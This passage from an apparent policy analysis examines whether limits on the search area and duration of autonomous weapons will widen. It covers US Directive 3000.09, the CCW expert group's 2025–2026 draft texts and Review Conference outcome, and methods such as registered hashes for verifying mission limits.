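States may also widen the limits because they fear each other. In his 2015 presentation, Scharre said no nation had announced it was building autonomous weapons, but states might race to build them "simply out of the fear of being left behind". The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium reports that many people expect autonomy to change warfare as much as the switch from the horse to the internal combustion engine did, and that some mention it alongside gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

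Rivalry could also lead armed forces to remove people from decisions. Wood and colleagues warn that as AI speeds up combat, armed forces may come to see people as a bottleneck and feel pressure to reduce human input, just as commanders have more machines to manage.

Whether this puts a state that holds back at a disadvantage depends on whether its rival would gain from wider limits. Suppose wider limits give a state a military benefit worth 3 points, whatever its rival does, but also lead to strikes on its own forces and neutral ships, a harm worth 1 point. Each state then does better by widening its limits, even if both would be safer if neither did. If the harm is worth 4 points instead, each does better by holding back, even if its rival doesn't. The claim about rivalry therefore depends on armed forces gaining from wider limits, which they do only in some missions.

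Rivals can also compete on speed while keeping the limits tight. The Consortium describes a simulated attack on an enemy ship that General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented at the 2019 Dubai Airshow. A satellite found the ship, and machines passed the data to surveillance aircraft and to command and control. The only human decision was to fire a missile from a destroyer. The attack was close to fully automated, but the network directed the missile at one ship that had already been located, so the missile did not have to search an ocean for a target.

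Faster data can shrink the area a missile has to search. An hour's delay in reporting a ship's position made the area where a Tomahawk might find it nine times as large. A navy that shares data faster than its rival may therefore have less need for a missile that can search a wide area.

A rival will probably jam the network. A navy that loses its satellite data and communication links has to either hold off attacking or send weapons to search for targets on their own. The better each side becomes at jamming, the stronger the case for weapons that can search without help. Fear can also lead states to build weapons that don't work very well, and a state that is losing a war may care less about hitting neutral ships.

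Even so, neither jamming nor fear gives a state much reason to leave out the boundary or the end time. A munition can store both in its memory and follow them without a communications link. Rivalry pushes states towards weapons that are faster, more numerous and less dependent on communications, but much less towards weapons with no limits on where or how long they operate.

Faster weapons can be dangerous even when they have strict limits. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, after an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading algorithms. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides interact in a similar way. Such an exchange could last only seconds and cover only a few square kilometres, so tight limits on area and time might not prevent it. Scharre suggests that states discuss "rules of the road" to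 prevent flash wars, since they are unlikely to share their algorithms.

### From wider limits to none

If all four premises are true, they give reasons to expect wider limits, but no reason to expect limits to disappear. A weapon that now searches 100 square kilometres for forty minutes might in future search 10,000 square kilometres for a week, but it would still have a boundary and an end time.

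The widening may also slow down, because the gain from a larger area shrinks once the weapon can search everywhere the enemy might be, while the risk of hitting something else keeps growing. A commander can easily set an end time, and she usually has some idea of when she will want her own troops to enter the area. A weapon that can search for a week can also carry out a forty-minute mission, so better equipment doesn't require her to set wider limits.

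CNA, an American defence research organisation, made a related objection in *AI and Autonomy in War* in 2018. It found that common fears about these weapons either did not match the technology or ignored the fact that armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process. It judged the actual risk from these dangers to be low. The commander's box shows why the process matters, since a person draws it even if the munition could search the whole province.

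This objection's point about technology is dated, since software can do far more than it could in 2018. Its point about process still matters, but the process protects people only if those involved have the time and information to do their jobs. If a planner approves a hundred boxes a day from old photographs, each mission has a limit, but perhaps no one has thought carefully about it.

The four premises don't establish that anyone will build the kind of future weapon people usually worry about, which moves, attacks many kinds of target and has no clear end to its mission. The conclusion can still be defended as true, though not very interesting, because it concerns only *some* future weapons. A single reckless state would be enough to make it true, and old minefields already lack an end time, though mines stay in one place.

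A better repair is to argue that some limits will become overwide, rather than that they will disappear:

1. Military pressure, creep and rivalry gradually widen the limits on some weapons.
2. What users know about the things a weapon might meet grows more slowly.
3. Therefore, on some missions, the limits will become too wide for users to foresee the attacks.

The army that widened its limits for ten years shows how this could happen. The area multiplied by the time grew about 237-fold. Suppose its staff could at first check everything in the area throughout the search, and that better drones and satellites now let them check 20 times as much. They can now check only about 8 per cent of what the weapon might encounter. Every order still includes an area and an end time, so the army can truthfully say that it limits its weapons.

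The repaired argument is much stronger because it does not require anyone to abolish a limit, or even to want to. It depends mainly on the claim that commanders' knowledge lags behind as limits widen, which is not always true. A commander with several drones over a small town may know more about it than her predecessor knew about a single street, and a live link lets her use that knowledge after launch. If surveillance improves faster than searches expand, wider limits may be no harder to judge than the earlier, narrower ones.

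But knowledge is most likely to lag where autonomy is most attractive. Jamming that cuts the link to a weapon may also cut the link to the drone watching the area. The owners of an uncrewed submarine will often know little about what it has found. Scharre has these settings in mind when he explains why armed forces might want such weapons.

### What would support each view

People who study these weapons disagree partly about what armed forces will do, and future evidence could favour some of their views over others.

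| View | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some participants at the ICRC's 2014 meeting: "fully autonomous" weapons are inevitable | A state deploys mobile weapons that choose their own objectives, with no area or end time |
| Scharre and Horowitz: wide-area loitering munitions are among the likeliest autonomous weapons in the near term | Armed forces buy more of them and use them without a link |
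| EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, drawing on Sauer: autonomy can be acceptable against incoming munitions with suitable limits, but cluttered settings need much more human judgement | Armed forces keep short, local limits on interceptors, and weapons with less human judgement cause more wrongful strikes in cluttered settings |
| Wood and colleagues: many autonomous weapons have only "last mile" autonomy | New weapons fly for longer, but spend most of the extra time travelling rather than searching |
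| ICRC, in 2021: armed forces are interested in more kinds of target, larger areas, longer periods and use in towns | Orders allow weapons to search populated areas for hours after the last human check |
| CNA: the risk from commonly feared dangers is low, partly because weapons are part of a larger process | Records show that planners regularly catch mistakes before launch |

Manufacturers publish a munition's range and flight time, but these figures don't show how long it searches for targets. A munition that flies for nine hours may spend eight of them travelling and one searching, or search for all nine. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know the area and end time that commanders set for real missions, and how old the commanders' information was at launch. Armed forces seldom publish any of this.

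## Rules that would keep the limits in place

Armed forces seldom publish the area and end time of a real mission, but some publish rules that govern their weapons and commanders. The United States has done so since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. States have also spent years in Geneva trying to agree on wording that would apply to all of them.

### The American directive

The 2012 version of the directive required an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 version keeps this rule and extends it to geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints.

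A time limit restricts area only slightly. A munition that flies at 200 km/h for forty minutes could end up anywhere in a circle of nearly 56,000 square kilometres. The 2012 wording required designers to make sure it stopped in time, and the 2023 wording also requires them to keep it within a set area.

Suppose a headwind delays the commander's radar-hunting munition, and it reaches its box five minutes before her forty-minute limit expires. When the time is up, the directive requires the munition to break off unless she gives it more time. If the enemy has jammed the link, it must break off. This settles Sauer's question about his imagined mine for these cases, but it means that jamming may end the mission.

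Both versions require the weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, but neither gives a figure for how broad those limits can be. If she orders a month-long search of a whole province, a munition that stays in the province and stops after a month has complied with this clause.

Another requirement might do more to tighten the limits. Designers must build every system so that its users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, described this as a current requirement in March 2026. It quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and functions of one weapon. It adds that the directive doesn't require manual control.

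This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a munition over farmland need different limits. But it makes it hard for anyone outside the department to say that a particular mission broke the rule.

The directive is also only a policy, so the department can rewrite it. Two Senate bills introduced in 2026 would put requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* concerns human judgment in the use of force, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* concerns design and safety. Both went to the Committee on Armed Services.

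### The draft of December 2025

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the GGE's May 2023 report said that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can engage, and the duration and scope of their operations.

Over the next three years the group met formally for 30 days under its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a draft that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, by the GGE on LAWS, goes further than the 2023 report. It says that states should ensure human judgement and control through several measures, including these:

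- limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects"
- a bar on the weapon significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization

This covers all three kinds of limit, and the ban on modification would rule out the hypothetical drone force that chose its own objectives. But the wording is that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must".

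The word "including" is harder to interpret. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, "including by" limiting its targets, area, duration and engagements. Governments could read these limits as compulsory or only as examples. A government that reads them as examples could argue that an excellent sensor lets it anticipate the effects as well as the limits would.

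"Significantly" is also open to interpretation. A munition might add four minutes to its forty-minute search whenever it finds nothing. Each extension is only a tenth of the original search, but ten of them double its length. Distance is no better as a measure, because moving the boundary by 200 metres might change nothing in a desert but bring a school inside the search area in a town.

The "and/or" in the draft would permit a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually disables itself. The draft sets no deadline for this. The German mine PARM would qualify because it deactivates after a set period.

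### The last week of talks

Some of these measures had been dropped before the final session began on 31 August 2026. The July draft no longer restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature, which is what the ICRC had understood "military objects" to mean.

The measures also no longer included the number of engagements. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from that week, the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking to restore it. The ICRC's representative also pointed out that the measures set no size for the area and no maximum time, and that some required only that a user "can" do certain things.

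If a rule requires only that users can limit the search area, a munition complies as long as its control screen has a field for the area, even if the user leaves that field empty. Bangladesh complained that wording of this kind risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted states to be able to choose among them according to the circumstances.

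On 3 September the Chair circulated another draft. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers often call a fact material if it would have affected someone's decision, and that would be a better test than a percentage. A change to the search area would be material if the commander might not have launched the munition had she known about it.

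The group worked past its Friday 4 September deadline and finished in the early hours of Saturday, so accounts differ on the date. The text it adopted by consensus is not binding, as Le Poidevin (2026) had explained for Reuters when the year's talks opened.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, states described what the text had gained and lost. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records their statements, which the table combines with the ICRC's comments on the earlier drafts.

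| Measure | December 2025 draft | What became of it by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Brazil said the report fell short of recognizing it |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Named, without figures | Not among the losses that France, Brazil and Mexico listed |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Named | Missing from a draft in the last week; several delegations wanted it back |
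| Restriction to military objects | Included | Missing from the July draft; the ICRC wanted it back |
| Bar on the weapon changing its own mission parameters | Included, if the change is significant | Absent, according to France |

The limits on targets, duration and area therefore seem to have survived in some form, though this is inferred from the lack of complaints by delegations about losing them. Panama did regret the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and that guidance may have included detail about these limits.

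It is not entirely clear what happened to the bar on self-modification. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still explaining how it read a paragraph on mission parameters. Either that paragraph changed in the last hours, or it survived in a form that France considered inadequate. France wanted experts to continue working on it.

This seems the most serious loss for limits, because a rule about a weapon's original boundary gives very little protection if the weapon can redraw that boundary itself. The general requirement of control and human judgement would still count against the drone force, but its makers could dispute its meaning.

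Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It reports that the group also deleted references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Brazil, Mexico and Cuba also complained about some of these deletions. Human Rights Watch and the three countries still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

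The group replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", which may help keep the limits in place. Israel had argued that the old phrase suggested a person continuously controlling the system, whereas people can also exercise judgement through its design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it. On that view, a boundary that a person sets before launch is a form of control. But a government could then treat the boundary as sufficient, however old the information used to set it.

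### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements.

In August 2026 it proposed wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in Amended Protocol II, so states have decades of experience with it.

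The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way. It would clearly stop an owner from switching the Super aEgis II sentry gun to its autonomous mode. It might also cover the gun itself, even if every owner required an operator to enter a password, because its maker designed it with that mode.

The ICRC says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Even a sentry gun overlooking a fenced border strip that no civilian can enter could fire on an enemy soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, because a sensor that reacts to heat and movement would not detect either condition. The ICRC also worries that, after the war, police forces could adopt the same guns, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups could acquire or modify them.

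The limits on the remaining weapons are less exact. The ICRC's August paper gives no maximum area or time, and it would be hard to choose one. A one-hour limit would prohibit a week-long search of empty ocean but allow a ten-minute search of a crowded market. States have agreed on figures for particular kinds of mine, such as the one-hour limit on drifting naval mines, so they might be able to agree on limits for one class of weapon at a time. A single figure for every autonomous weapon would almost certainly be too strict for some and too loose for others.

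### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. In its view, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, people must control how the weapons function, and each state should decide how to exercise that control. It also thought the weapons could reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent.

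The United States accepts more of the common text but has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. It prefers that states explain how the existing rules apply and voluntarily exchange information on how they follow them. India wanted to avoid stigmatizing the technology, and Türkiye did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

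Some argue that existing law suffices because IHL already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. On this view, a commander who lets a munition roam so widely that she can't foresee its strikes is already breaking the law, and a new treaty would either repeat this rule or forbid harmless attacks.

This is right about the extreme cases, but it helps much less with the 20 square kilometre search that has a 9.6 per cent chance of a false match, because lawyers who accept the existing rule could still disagree about whether to allow that search. More detailed rules could settle at least some of these disputes before launch.

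It is also odd to refuse to write down a rule because it already exists. If IHL already prohibits weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate or limit, states should give up very little by repeating the prohibition in a non-binding report. Türkiye was cautious because it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the law on attacks, and it didn't want the word "must" to suggest that the treaty's rules bind everyone. That concern is a reason for careful drafting, and Türkiye dealt with it by putting its interpretation on record, but it doesn't explain why the report should say less about the prohibition.

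Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that an air defence system may have only seconds to react, so no one could intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to constant supervision, but a crew can still limit where the system fires and for how long, and switch it off afterwards. The ICRC agrees that IHL doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but holds that people must control its effects in a particular attack.

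Türkiye's position on autonomy is close to this. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the text did not preclude autonomous functions, such as navigation or self-protection, "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This seems sensible because it rejects a requirement for constant human control without supporting weapons that set their own parameters. But anyone who accepts it still needs a way to decide when the authorized parameters are too wide.

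### The Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the CCW's 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block the start of negotiations.

At the preparatory meeting, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand were among those that wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States thought the work would almost certainly take several years and require more sessions a year, perhaps with subgroups on legal and technical questions. Singapore warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out of it. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a protocol within one year.

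The Review Conference met under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

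The word "elaborate" is useful at a conference that needs consensus. It lets states that want a treaty say that the group is now writing an instrument, not merely discussing one, without requiring states that don't want a treaty to concede that the instrument will bind them.

A rule's legal form matters, but perhaps less than the campaign for a treaty implies. A binding protocol would be harder to abandon than a policy like the American directive. But CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, and 106 of the convention's 128 parties have accepted Amended Protocol II. The wording of a rule matters too. If armed forces followed both, a binding rule that a user "can" limit the search area would protect civilians less than a non-binding rule that requires her to limit it.

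States frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule could negotiate in another forum. The ICRC points to an October resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. In September, India, South Africa and South Korea had warned against splitting the work between forums. Both sides can cite the ban on anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Most states have joined it, but Russia, China and the United States have not.

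### Checking a limit that nobody can see

Suppose states agreed on strict limits, and inspectors visited a depot holding a thousand of the radar-hunting munitions. They could measure the battery, examine the receiver and watch a test flight. This would show that a munition can travel 300 km and stay in the air for six hours. But the inspectors could not see from the outside the software boundary at 100 km or the timer that ends the search after three hours.

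A state could let inspectors read a weapon's software and then install a different version after the inspection. For the same reason, an honest state couldn't prove that it hadn't changed the software.

The December draft has no provision for inspections between states. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and could share its practices voluntarily. Voluntary sharing, like the exchanges the United States proposes, could help a careful government improve its procedures but wouldn't expose a careless or dishonest one. Türkiye has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Its concern is understandable, since an enemy who knew exactly how a weapon recognizes its targets could design a way to fool it.

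States could instead keep the details secret at launch and prove them later. This might work as follows:

1. Before launch, the operator's computer saves the mission parameters and the software version in a file.
2. The computer turns the file into a short code, or hash. Changing even one digit of the file would produce a completely different hash.
3. The state sends the hash, but not the file, to a neutral body that records the time.
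4. If someone disputes a strike, the state hands over the file, and the neutral body checks that it produces the same hash.

A match would show that nobody had rewritten the file after the strike. The file would also need some random characters. Without them, an enemy who obtained the hash could try likely search areas until one matched.

The method shows what was in the file but doesn't prove that the munition followed it. A dishonest state could also register several files for one munition and later produce the most convenient one. The neutral body could prevent this by allowing only one file per serial number, but it would then need a reliable list of munitions. The state could also refuse to hand the file over, although a refusal would look suspicious.

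A manufacturer could make the boundary harder to change by storing it in a chip that accepts only updates with a particular digital signature. This would stop soldiers in the field from removing the boundary, though not the government that holds the signing key. Giving the key to a foreign body would solve that problem, but few governments would let outsiders decide whether their weapons can be updated during a war.

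Physical limits are much easier to check. Inspectors can see that a munition has a small battery, one warhead, or a receiver that detects only radar. Changing these in a thousand munitions would take time and might be noticed. But a small battery also shortens missions in which an operator watches throughout and approves the strike. Limiting battery size works particularly poorly for uncrewed submarines, which need great endurance just to reach their patrol areas.

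Armed forces could also announce the zone and period in which their weapons may attack, much as the 1907 convention requires states to announce the danger zones of mines they no longer watch. Anyone could then see that a strike outside the zone was a breach or a malfunction, without inspecting the weapon's software. But the announcement would also warn the enemy. The evidence would come only after a strike, and investigators would still have to work out whose weapon it was.

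Many rules of war influence what armies do even without inspections, partly because armies train their soldiers to follow them. A state also gains less by cheating on a boundary than by hiding a missile, because it has its own reasons to keep its weapons away from its troops. Rules are therefore still worth having without inspections, though the lack of inspections is a reason to prefer rules that leave evidence of whether states followed them.

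Even a perfect record of the software wouldn't show whether the limits were too wide, because that depends on what the commander knew. Investigators would also need to know when someone last checked the area and what they saw. The file that the state registers before launch could include the time and source of that check, which would add almost nothing to its size. Investigators could then tell whether the commander had sent the munition into an area that nobody had checked for a week.
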